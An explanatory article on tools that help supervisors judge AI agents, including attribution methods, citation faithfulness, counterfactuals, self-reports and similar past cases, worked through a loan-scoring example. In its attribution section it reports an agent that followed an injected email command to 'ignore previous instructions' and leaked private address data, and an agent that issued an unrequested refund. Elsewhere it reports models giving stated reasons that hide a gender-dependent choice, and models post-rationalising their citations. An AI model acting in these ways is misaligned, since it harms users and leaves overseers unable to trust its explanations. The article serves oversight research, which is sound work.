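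Most tasks a supervisor hands over are new, so the agent has no record on the exact task. Someone has to choose a group of similar tasks, and measured reliability is then an average over that group. The agent's stated confidence can distinguish between tasks within the group, if the agent can tell which ones it is more likely to get right. A supervisor who has both can check how often the agent succeeded on similar tasks when it stated about the same confidence, provided there are enough of those tasks to estimate a success rate.

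## Which inputs influenced the answer

Influence information shows how much each input contributed to the agent's answer. The officer can compare this with what ought to matter and look for a mistake in the current case. A success rate doesn't help with that, because it only shows how often the agent has been right on similar cases. The officer has a reason to override a refusal if the applicant's first name counted heavily towards it, but less so if the main influence was something relevant, such as missed payments.

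Cancro and colleagues found that agents report the influence of inputs in two ways. Some give an amount for each input, such as how much each word of a product review counted in judging whether the review was genuine. Others only indicate which inputs they are using. For example, a self-driving car can highlight the objects it is considering. A passenger can then notice that the car has missed a cyclist, but cannot tell how much weight it gives to the objects it has found.

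Influence can also be global or local. Global weights describe the whole model and are the same for every case, like the −0.8 for each missed payment in the loan formula. Local contributions describe one answer. For example, missed payments lower the score by 1.6 for an applicant who missed two, and don't change it for an applicant who missed none.

In their Broward County experiment, Dodge and colleagues showed global weights as rows of plus and minus signs, identical for every defendant. Participants rated predictions that depended on a defendant's race as less fair than the others. This difference was smaller among participants who saw the global weights than among those who saw which changes would have reversed the prediction. The experiment did not include local contributions, so it cannot show whether they would have exposed the problem as well.

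### Shapley values

The best-known way to calculate local contributions comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Researchers apply the same rule to a prediction, with the inputs as the members. They start from a baseline, which is a reference applicant, and switch the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values. Each input gets credit for the change in the output when it is switched. Because the credit can depend on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

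φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here *d* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out input *i*. |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only those inputs have the applicant's values. The last bracket is the change in the output from switching input *i* to the applicant's value after the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

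Suppose a lender gives one point to applicants who have both a job and a guarantor, and compares an applicant who has both with one who has neither. Adding the job first doesn't change the score, and adding the guarantor then raises it by one point. If the guarantor is added first, the job raises the score instead. Averaged over the two orders, each contributes half a point.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain why the rule is popular. It is the only one that meets four conditions:

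- The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction.
- Two inputs with interchangeable effects get equal credit.
- An input that never changes the output gets none.
- If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

The exact calculation needs 2^*d* outputs, which is rarely feasible beyond about 20 inputs, so programs usually sample some of the orders.

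### Why the baseline matters

In an additive model such as the loan formula, the order makes no difference, and the Shapley value is simply

contribution = coefficient × (applicant's value − baseline value).

The table shows the coefficients, then the contributions to the applicant's score of 0.5, measured against three baselines. Each baseline lists income in thousands, missed payments and years in job.

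| | Income | Missed payments | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | +0.05 | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| Contribution from (0, 0, 0) | +2.50 | −1.60 | +0.60 |
| Contribution from the average applicant (45, 1, 5) | +0.25 | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| Contribution from (30, 2, 0) | +1.00 | 0 | +0.60 |

Missed payments are the largest factor when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, but they contribute nothing when the comparison is with a new employee who earns 30 thousand and has also missed two payments. The applicant, the formula and the recommendation are the same in both rows. Telling the supervisor that missed payments "mattered most" therefore means little without also giving the baseline.

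The average applicant is a common choice for comparison, but it can mislead an officer who has to approve or refuse. The contributions in that row add up to −0.95, although the agent recommends approval. They show why this applicant scores lower than the average applicant, who scores 1.45, but not why this applicant's score is above zero. An applicant exactly on the approval threshold would suit the officer's decision better. But many applicants score zero, and comparing with each would give different contributions.

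### Inputs that move together

Switching inputs one at a time can produce combinations that no real person could have. Suppose the formula also used age, and a 58-year-old had spent 35 years in the same job. Replacing only the age with a baseline of 25 gives a 25-year-old with 35 years in the job. The agent will still score this combination, and the contributions will partly depend on that score, even though no repayment data could support it.

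An alternative is to average the agent's output over real people who share the inputs already switched. This avoids inventing impossible applicants but can give credit to inputs the agent ignores. Suppose an agent uses only income, and income rises exactly in step with years in the job. This method gives each input half the credit because income can be worked out from years in the job, while switching the inputs separately gives all the credit to income. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches are guaranteed to agree only when the inputs are independent.

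The right method depends on what the supervisor wants to find out. Suppose a lender's records include ethnicity, but its formula uses postcode and ignores ethnicity. Changing each input separately gives ethnicity a contribution of zero, which correctly describes the formula. Averaging over real people may give ethnicity a nonzero contribution, which could alert the lender that postcode is acting as a proxy for it.

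### LIME, gradients and attention

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model around one case. A program makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, gets the agent's answer for each, and fits a linear formula to the answers, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. The method works with any agent that will answer repeated queries.

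Its main weakness is that the result depends on which copies count as close. Suppose an agent refuses anyone who has missed more than four payments but otherwise ignores missed payments. For an applicant who has missed two, missed payments appear to have no effect if the copies range from one to three, but a large effect if they range up to eight. The copies can also be unrealistic, like the impossible applicants above.

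A gradient map measures how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. Computing it requires access to the model's internals. Its main weakness is that an important input can have a tiny gradient. The model gave the high earner with six missed payments a 99% chance of repaying, mainly because of an income of 200 thousand. Another thousand of income would raise that chance by only 0.04 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for the original applicant. The integrated gradients method avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the case, but the result then depends on the choice of baseline.

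Language models also compute attention weights, which set how much each word draws on each earlier word. A large weight does not necessarily mean a large influence, because the information drawn from a word may have no effect on the answer. A model also has many separate sets of these weights, called attention heads, which may do different jobs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) starts from the plain average of the heads, then trains a coefficient for each head so that the weighted total predicts how the answer would change without a given source. This approach uses attention to estimate the result of a removal test with less computation.

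### How much the methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared LIME, a Shapley method and four gradient methods on criminal records, German loan applications, news articles and photographs. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 inputs, than on the criminal records, which had seven. When the methods ranked the 11 most important words in news articles, most pairs had the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On photographs, LIME and the Shapley method ranked regions of the image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods gave rankings of individual pixels that were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

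Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients consistently disagreed with gradients multiplied by the input's value. The first two rows of the loan table show why. The coefficients, ordered by size, rank missed payments first, years in job second and income third. The contributions from zero rank income first, missed payments second and years in job third. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.5, even though both describe the formula exactly. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline and other settings.

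A supervisor who sees one chart cannot tell that another method would have given a different one. Specialists do see these disagreements, but they have no agreed way to choose between methods. Of 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often met such disagreements. One recalled a refused loan where one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. In a later survey, 86% of answers about resolving disagreements were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing what to do. This may be one reason to expect little from contribution charts, which made no detectable difference in the nine-person test described earlier.

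### Documents, tool results and instructions

A language-model agent's inputs are passages of text, including the user's request, standing instructions, retrieved documents, stored memories and tool results. The most direct way to test a passage's influence is to remove it and recompute the probability of the original answer. If the probability falls from 80% to 10%, the passage had a large influence.

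Removing one passage at a time fails when two passages contain the same fact, because the answer stays likely without either. *ContextCite* (2024) therefore removes passages in random combinations. *SelfCite* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. A program repeatedly leaves out a random selection of sentences.
2. Each time, it computes the probability that the model would give its original answer.
3. It fits a linear formula that predicts this probability, on a log-odds scale, from which sentences were present. A sentence's coefficient is its influence.

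When two sentences contain the same fact, some combinations leave out both, so each can get about half the credit.

In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to an agent's actions. They reveal the agent's history one step at a time and record how much each step raises the log-probability of the action it eventually took. Within the most influential steps, they score each sentence by how much the action's probability falls when the sentence is removed and how well the sentence alone supports the action. In one of their cases, a user asked for news of a delayed parcel and the agent issued a refund. The method traced the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. In another case, an agent was asked to read an email and sent private address data to an outsider. The highest-scoring sentence was a command in the email to ignore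 previous instructions.

A supervisor could act on either finding, because neither source should have had that effect. The evidence for the method's accuracy is weaker. In 94% of tests, the sentence it ranked highest was one that all five human readers had marked as influential, compared with 81% for simpler removal methods. But the tests came from only eight histories, and the readers were judging what had probably influenced the agent because they could not observe it directly.

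An action can also have more than one source. When an airline agent cancels a booking, the decision to cancel may come from a policy and the booking number from the customer's first message. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets the supervisor ask about one aspect of an action, and a benchmark of 1,396 such questions with human-checked answers. Single removal and ContextCite, run on small stand-in models, ranked the correct source first for 32% to 45% of the test questions. The best commercial model that read the whole record did so for 60.4%, and the paper's system for 64.5%. That system's answers trace a plausible path through the record but don't test what happened inside the model.

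A developer can test causes more directly by changing a step and running the agent again from there, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes. If a hidden instruction in a customer's message leads an agent to decide on a refund, blaming the later step that issued the payment would miss the cause. Reading the record is an unreliable way to find such causes. The paper cites a benchmark of failed runs on which language models identified the faulty step at most about 14% of the time. Replaying is slower, though, and one changed outcome could be due to chance because agents vary between runs.

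### Citations the agent writes itself

Many agents cite a source for each statement, but they write these citations as part of the answer, and no removal test confirms that the sources influenced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also helped cause the statement. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer without using any document and then cite one that agrees, so the citation is correct but not faithful.

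Most published figures on citation quality measure how often the cited source supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), for example, quotes rates from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. These figures don't show whether the agent used the source.

Wallat and colleagues tested influence by copying a few words from a model's answer into a document it had not cited, then asking the question again. When the copied statement reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it in 57% of cases if the document was relevant to the question, and in 12% if the document was chosen at random.

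Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and checked what it cited without the copied words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available. Citations moved in this way for 14.8%, 14.0% and 9.1% of statements on three question sets about Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set about other web pages. Three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers showed no detectable improvement.

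These results show that a model can cite a passage because of its wording alone, but the rates are hard to interpret. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the new passage did contain the copied words, so a model told to answer from the passages could cite it without breaking its instructions. A citation that stays in place isn't necessarily faithful either, because the model may have answered from memory both times.

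A correct citation may be enough for a supervisor who can read the source and trusts it, since the statement is then right however the model arrived at it. Whether the model actually used the source matters more when it is hard to judge if the source supports the statement, as in a long legal document, or when the source may change. For example, an agent that answers from memory will repeat last year's interest rate after the bank updates the cited document. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), errors rose by up to about 70% when models relied on a misleading document instead of what they knew, and by about 30% when they relied on memory but needed the document.

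The supervisor could ask the agent whether an answer came from a document or from memory. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how four models reply when asked this. After a model had answered a factual question, they replaced the document before asking about the source. The model's reply never changed, although the model could quote the new document. They then replaced the model's stored internal values for the question and answer with those from another run, where the question and answer had the same wording but the document was different. Every reply then matched that other run.

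So the replies depend on something left over from producing the answer rather than on rereading the document. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the replies are accurate. The researchers kept only runs in which the model had first given the expected reply, and the stored values may record that a document contained the answer, not that the model used it. For example, a model that can name the capital of France without the document answers "Paris" whether the document gives the capital or is about something else, but it names the document as its source only when the document gives the capital.

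### Sensible weights and wrong answers

Influence information is most useful when the agent relied on something it should have ignored, such as a name or an instruction hidden in an email, and much less useful when the agent used the right inputs in slightly wrong proportions. Suppose the agent takes 0.8 off the loan score for each missed payment when it should take off 1.1. With the correct weight, the applicant's score would be −0.1 instead of 0.5, and the agent should recommend refusal. Compared with the average applicant, missed payments would contribute −1.1 instead of −0.8, but the signs and order of the three contributions would be the same, so an officer who sees −0.8 can't tell that it should be −1.1.

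Comparing the agent's weights with the supervisor's view also favours agents that share the supervisor's mistakes. If both give too much weight to years in the job, the agent's weights will look sensible. But weights that reflect a real pattern the supervisor doesn't know about will look wrong, and the supervisor may override a better judgement.

Contributions also can't reveal a fact that the agent never received, such as the applicant's coming redundancy. An officer who already knows about it can notice that the formula has no input for it, much as some of Dodge and colleagues' participants objected that their model ignored the time since a defendant's last offence. But nothing in the list would prompt other officers to make a phone call.

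## What would have to change for a different answer

A list of contributions doesn't show how close a decision was. Missed payments lowered this applicant's score, but the officer can't tell from that whether one more would have reversed the recommendation. Sensitivity information does show this, because it gives how far inputs would have to change for the answer to change. Changing one input at a time in the loan formula gives these results:

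| Input | Applicant's value | Agent recommends refusal at | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 thousand | 40 thousand or less | 10 thousand less |
| Missed payments | 2 | 3 or more | 1 more |
| Years in job | 3 | Half a year or less | 2.5 years less |

With a third missed payment, for example, the score would be −0.3 and the chance of repaying 43%.

The officer already knew from the 62% confidence that the decision was close. The table shows how close it was in units the officer can compare with documents. If the credit file is two months old, the applicant may have missed another payment since, which would turn the approval into a refusal. The income may include 12 thousand of overtime that is about to end, and the remaining 38 thousand would also mean refusal. An error of two and a half years in the job record is less likely, and the officer could check it with one call to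 the employer.

Cancro and colleagues say the supervisor can also use this information to compare the agent's decision boundary, the line between one answer and the other, with their own. In their example, an agent would have predicted that a 26-year-old defendant was unlikely to reoffend if the defendant had been 29. A judge who sees no reason for three years to matter that much has grounds to question the prediction. But every rule with a cut-off has people just on either side of it, so a prediction that a small change would reverse is not necessarily wrong. In interviews by Binns and colleagues, one participant found such exact figures "mean" and could not see why the cut-off was where it was, which the figures don't explain.

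### Searching for the smallest change

For a simple formula, anyone can work out these changes by hand. For a complex model, a program has to search for them. Researchers call the changed input a counterfactual, and the search looks for the one closest to the original:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) over all *x*′ in *A*, subject to *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*).

- *x* is the applicant's actual data, and *x*′ is a changed version.
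- *f* is the agent's answer, so the condition requires the changed version to get a different one.
- *A* is the set of changes the search may consider. It can require whole numbers of missed payments, for instance, or keep age fixed.
- *d* is the distance, which measures how large a change is.

Choosing the distance is hard because, as *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out, the inputs rarely share a scale. Nothing in the data determines how many pounds of income equal one missed payment. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) suggests dividing each change by the typical spread of that input and adding up the results:

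*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| / *s*ᵢ.

The paper measures the spread *s*ᵢ by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. If *s*ᵢ is instead the standard deviation used earlier (15 thousand, 1 payment and 4 years), the three changes in the table have sizes of 0.67, 1 and 0.63, so the smallest change that leads to refusal is the shorter time in the job.

Many programs replace the strict condition with a penalty and minimise

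λ × (*p*(*x*′) − *t*)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *p* is the agent's probability, *t* is the target probability and λ sets how much reaching the target matters. If λ is too small, the search does not reach the boundary. With λ = 10 and a target of 50%, leaving the applicant unchanged costs 10 × (0.622 − 0.5)² = 0.15, which is less than the 0.63 it costs to reach the boundary, so the search would return the original applicant. The model's coefficients stay fixed throughout and only the applicant's data change, the reverse of training. The program usually starts from several random points and keeps the best result, because a single search can get stuck at a change that is only the smallest in its neighbourhood.

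### When several changes are about equally small

The sizes 0.63 and 0.67 are so close that a minor choice determines which change the officer sees. If the spread for years in the job were 3 instead of 4, the size of that change would be 0.83 and the program would report the income change. If distance is instead measured by the number of inputs changed, all three changes tie. If it is measured by the largest single change, the best option spreads the change across inputs, and an applicant with an income of 45 thousand and 1.7 years in the job would also be refused. *GeCo* (2021) uses a weighted mixture of the number of changes, their average size and the largest one, so someone also has to choose the weights.

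This choice can influence the reader. An officer who sees only "refusal with half a year in the job" may conclude that the approval is safe, because the applicant has clearly been there longer, while one who sees only "refusal with one more missed payment" will probably check the credit file. Both messages are true. The agent can instead show several different kinds of change, and some search methods include a term that favors variety. For an agent with few inputs, it is simpler to show the change needed for each one, as in the table.

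The best distance also depends on the reader. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) describes distance as the effort a person would need to get from one set of values to the other, which suits a refused applicant who wants to know what to do. A distance based on how likely the record is to be wrong by that amount would serve the officer better. By that measure, one unrecorded missed payment is probably a much smaller change than 2.5 years in the job, although the usual formula treats it as the larger one.

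### Implausible changes and effects in the world

A search without limits can return cases that could not exist. If it allowed fractions, it would offer 2.63 missed payments as a change just as small as the shorter time in the job. For an applicant with an income of 60 thousand and otherwise the same data, it would report that the agent would refuse someone with −2 years in the job, when it should report that no possible number of years would change the answer. Less obvious cases are more dangerous. For example, a combination of age, income and job may be possible but absent from the records, and the boundary between the agent's answers there may be an accident of the formula.

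Changing an input in the formula is also different from making that change in real life. Suppose an applicant with an income of £35,000, two missed payments and three years in the job gets a score of −0.25 and is refused. Another £6,000 of income would bring approval if nothing else changed. But if the applicant gets that income by moving to a new job that pays £42,000, the years in the job fall to zero and the score drops to −0.5. The formula may also reflect only that people with higher incomes have repaid more often, perhaps because they also have savings, so it doesn't show that more income would make this applicant more likely to repay. *FOCUS* (2019) notes that the best change for the algorithm need not be the best in the real world.

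A large distance from the boundary also doesn't show that the answer is right. It means that small errors in the inputs won't change the answer, but the formula itself could be wrong. For the high earner with six missed payments, income would have to fall from 200 thousand to 104 thousand before the agent recommended refusal, so no ordinary data error would reverse the recommendation. But this distance, like the applicant's estimated 99% chance of repaying, comes from extrapolating far beyond the bank's records, where the formula may not hold.

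### Finding an improper factor

Sensitivity information is clearest when the changed input should have no effect. If changing only a defendant's race changes the prediction, as happened for some defendants in Dodge and colleagues' data, the supervisor doesn't need a distance measure or the right answer to see the problem. The test can also contradict a stated reason. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the car again hit the men.

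An answer that stays the same when only race changes is weaker evidence than one that changes. Race may affect the score, but not enough to change the answer, so the supervisor should compare scores as well as answers. The agent may also use a proxy for race, such as postcode, which this test leaves the same.

Another way to test how information affects a language model's answer is to remove it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They ran each decision with every combination of two genders and four races, and once with neither. Adding race and gender moved GPT-4.1's log-odds of answering yes up or down by 3.85 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance of yes into 98% or 2%. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B,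 the average was 1.34.

They then asked the models what they would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender. These answers were even further from the true blinded answers than the ordinary ones. The average difference rose from 3.85 to 9.24 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.34 to 5.46 for Qwen. The reliable method was to send the case without those details to a fresh copy of the model. When the models could do this themselves, GPT-4.1 did so in 35% of the cases where it had to estimate its blinded decision, but 18% of its requests still contained gendered pronouns. A supervisor who relies on such a test should therefore read what the copy received.

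### Asking a language model what would change its answer

In other experiments, researchers have asked models for a change that would reverse their answer, and then run the changed input. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on simplified data about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset had two to four inputs and included every combination of their values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers collected a model's prediction for every case, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter each case so that its prediction would flip, and submitted the altered case in a new conversation.

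On the income data, 97% of the changes worked when the models could change as much as they liked, and 36% when they had to make the smallest change that would work. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because many changes were far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data 46% of the time. Mayne and colleagues measured this overshoot as

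*d*(*x*, model's change) − *d*(*x*, smallest change that works).

On the heart data, o3's changes overshot the smallest change needed by an average of half the dataset's full span. A doctor would learn from such a change that a very healthy patient would get a different prediction, but not how close this patient was to getting one. Even when asked for the smallest change, all the models together gave it in only 15% of their answers across the datasets. Random variation does not explain the failures, since 91% of one model's failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question.

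In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested how often ten open models could reverse their own answers by editing film reviews or pairs of sentences. Success rates ranged from 3% to 96%, and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. But a model can reverse its verdict on a review by replacing "dull" with "engaging", which requires little knowledge of the point at which its verdict would change. When the models first listed the words behind their answer, their edits more closely matched the words that people had marked as important, but did not reverse the answer more reliably. An edit that looks sensible to a supervisor may therefore not be a good guide to what the model will do.

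A supervisor may instead propose the change and ask whether it would matter. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) added a hint to each question, either the user's opinion on a moral question or a suggested answer to an exam question. They later asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, answered yes in the 150 cases for each kind of hint where removing the hint did change its answer.

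| | User's opinion | Exam hint |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 19% |
| After training on about 40,000 tested changes | 11% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, judging from the same conversation | 32% | 62% |

Qwen rarely answered yes when the hint had made no difference, so only its "yes" was informative. Before training, the much smaller Qwen3-8B had the opposite fault of answering yes almost every time.

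The table also raises the question of whether a model knows anything about itself that an outsider does not. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on records of their own and each other's behaviour, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. In the 2026 study, however, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped other models predict its answers to related cases better than explanations from outside models did. Those explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, although 5% to 15% of explanations misled every predictor. The results may differ because Mayne and colleagues used classification tasks with a few named inputs, while Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in open-ended conversations.

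Another difficulty is that training a model to describe its behaviour can change that behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on descriptions of their earlier behaviour while holding that behaviour roughly steady. Where old and new behaviour differed, the models described the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. This advantage for the new behaviour disappeared when the training did not hold behaviour steady. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn that ordinary training can also teach a model to report from signals that only accompany the real cause. Training on altered values made the reports more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data.

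### Checking the claim by running the agent again

The supervisor can test any of these predictions instead of trusting it. For example, anyone with access to the agent can enter an income of 39 thousand and see whether it recommends refusal. For the loan formula, this takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time. Confidence is harder to check, because one repaid loan cannot confirm that 62% was right.

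Testing a language model requires repeated runs because its answers vary. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. A difference that large is unmistakable, but smaller ones can arise by chance. If two versions of a prompt each produce some behaviour half the time, their measured rates can easily differ by 40 percentage points with ten runs of each, and by 25 with 30 runs of each. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted a change as effective only if it moved the rate by at least 50 points.

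Their automated investigations tested roughly 5 to 15 changes each and cost between $0.90 and $1.90, not counting the cost of running the model under study. But the answers were short. If an agent's task costs $5 and takes two hours, testing a single change with 30 runs that include it and 30 that don't would cost $300 and take 120 hours of agent time.

Side effects make this harder still, because a supervisor can't ask an agent to cancel the same booking 60 times or send 60 emails to a customer. The runs need a copy of the system with simulated tools, and someone has to build that copy and keep it close enough to the original for the results to apply. An easier test is to restore the record from just before an action, change one input and ask the agent for its next action without carrying it out. This works well for checking, for example, whether the agent would still issue the refund if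 the customer's message lacked a certain sentence. The result can mislead if the agent read that sentence many steps earlier, because the steps in between still reflect the original message.

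## Similar past cases

Case-based information shows real past cases, whereas the sensitivity table described hypothetical applicants, such as this one with a third missed payment. The loan officer might see two earlier applicants with nearly the same file and learn whether they repaid. The officer can then look at the details of each case, which are lost when a success rate reduces many cases to one number.

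### Finding the nearest cases

A program usually finds similar cases in three steps:

1. It represents every case as a list of numbers. For the loan agent, these are income, missed payments and years in job. For images and text, they are usually a neural network's internal activations.
2. It computes the distance from the present case to each case in the records.
3. It retrieves the nearest few and shows their inputs, the agent's answers and the true outcomes.

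Suppose the bank calculates the distance between two cases by dividing their differences in income by 10 thousand, in missed payments by 1 and in years by 4, then taking the square root of the sum of the squares. Case B below differs from the applicant (50, 2, 3) by 2 thousand and one year, so its distance is √(0.2² + 0.25²) = 0.32. The last column shows what happens if the bank divides the difference in missed payments by 10 instead of 1.

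| Case | Income, missed payments, years | Agent's answer | Outcome | Distance | Distance with missed payments ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 2, 3 | Approve | Repaid | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 48, 2, 4 | Approve | Defaulted | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| C | 50, 1, 2 | Approve | Repaid | 1.03 | 0.27 |

With the first distance, the two nearest cases are A, where the loan was repaid, and B, where it was not. With the second, the two nearest are A and C, and both loans were repaid. The officer would get a more encouraging message with the second distance, although the applicant, the agent and the records are the same.

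One missed payment counts as much as 10 thousand of income in the first distance and 1 thousand in the second. In the agent's formula it counts as much as 16 thousand, so the second distance nearly ignores a factor that strongly affects the agent's score. But a distance can follow the agent too closely. An applicant with an income of 66 thousand, three missed payments and three years in the job also scores exactly 0.5. A program that compared only scores would treat the two applicants as identical, and the officer would not learn whether the agent is right to score them the same.

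Microsoft's design guidance warns against criteria for similarity that mean nothing to users, and against showing too few or too many examples. Two cases are too few to estimate a repayment rate. If applicants like this one repay 62% of the time, there is a 47% chance that exactly one of two will repay. If they repay only 40% of the time, the chance is 48%, so a one-to-one split gives the officer almost no evidence about which rate is right. One remedy is to show a summary of a larger group along with the individual cases, as Suresh, Lewis and colleagues do for heart traces in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*.

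### Which cases to show

Cancro and colleagues describe studies that present two training cases, the nearest one with the same answer as the current case and the nearest one with a different answer. For the loan applicant, the nearest case with the same answer is A. An agent can nearly always find a case with the same answer, even when that answer is wrong, so finding one is not evidence that the answer is right.

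The nearest case with a different answer might be an applicant with an income of 41 thousand, two missed payments and two years in the job, whom the agent scored at −0.15 and refused. The officer can ask whether a difference of 9 thousand in income and one year in the job justifies treating these two people differently. Unlike the result of a counterfactual search, a past case always has a possible combination of inputs, because it really occurred. However, it usually lies beyond the decision boundary rather than on it, and the true outcome of a refused application is usually unknown.

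"Different" can also refer to the outcome. The applicant in Case B got the same recommendation as the present applicant and then defaulted, so Case B is the most similar past case in which the agent is known to have been wrong. A program that retrieves cases only by the agent's answer might never show it.

A typical example, or prototype, represents a whole class. Among past applicants who repaid, the bank could choose the one with the smallest average distance to the others. A new officer could learn from this example what a good borrower usually looks like, but little about an applicant close to the threshold. According to Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, prototypes help people understand why a model assigns a case to a class, while similar cases shown with predictions and true outcomes can also reveal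 how the model makes mistakes.

The agent can also compare the current case with an accepted standard case. Cancro and colleagues cite a proposal to compare a patient's symptoms with those of a textbook diagnosis. The textbook does not come from the agent's training data, so the comparison can expose a fault in that data. But a patient with an unusual form of a disease will match the textbook poorly even if the agent's diagnosis is right.

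### Examples in a drawing game

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) tested two kinds of examples on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. Both kinds came from the network's training drawings. Normative examples showed other people's drawings of the object the user was trying to draw. Microsoft's *Image recognition* illustrates these with the drawings used to train the system to recognise an avocado. Comparative examples showed similar drawings of other objects, which the network might have confused with the user's drawing.

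When the network failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve users' opinions. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people.

Players knew what they had drawn, so they could tell whether the network was wrong without the examples. The study therefore measured their opinions of the system, not their decisions about when to trust it. Still, normative examples made the system seem more capable just after it had failed, which is a little worrying. The less flattering comparative examples may be more useful to a supervisor.

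*Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) points to a related risk. In its two experiments, with 349 people in total, those who saw examples retrieved to explain a neural network's classifications judged the network's mistakes to be more correct.

### Detecting an error from examples

A poor match can be a sign that the agent is extrapolating. For the applicant with an income of 200 thousand and six missed payments, suppose the nearest past case is someone with an income of 90 thousand and four missed payments, who repaid. By the bank's first distance, this case is 11.2 away, compared with 0.20 for case A. An out-of-distribution detector would also flag the applicant, but the officer can see what is unusual about the file by comparing it with the past case.

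The officer can notice this only if the display shows the inputs or the distance. The sample message in Cancro and colleagues' survey gives the closest match and its outcome. If an agent doesn't also give the distance, "the closest match repaid" sounds equally reassuring whether that distance is 0.20 or 11.2.

A close match can also reveal something the formula leaves out. Suppose the officer opens B's file and finds that B lost their job a month after getting the loan. The officer now has a reason to phone the current applicant's employer, which a 50% success rate for the two nearest cases would not have provided.

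Chen and colleagues found that showing people two similar training cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer, reduced overreliance on the AI. They asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes and classifying short biographies with the AI's help. People using the examples did better than either people or the AI alone. Participants' comments suggested that the examples helped them form their own view of a case and showed them when a prediction was unreliable.

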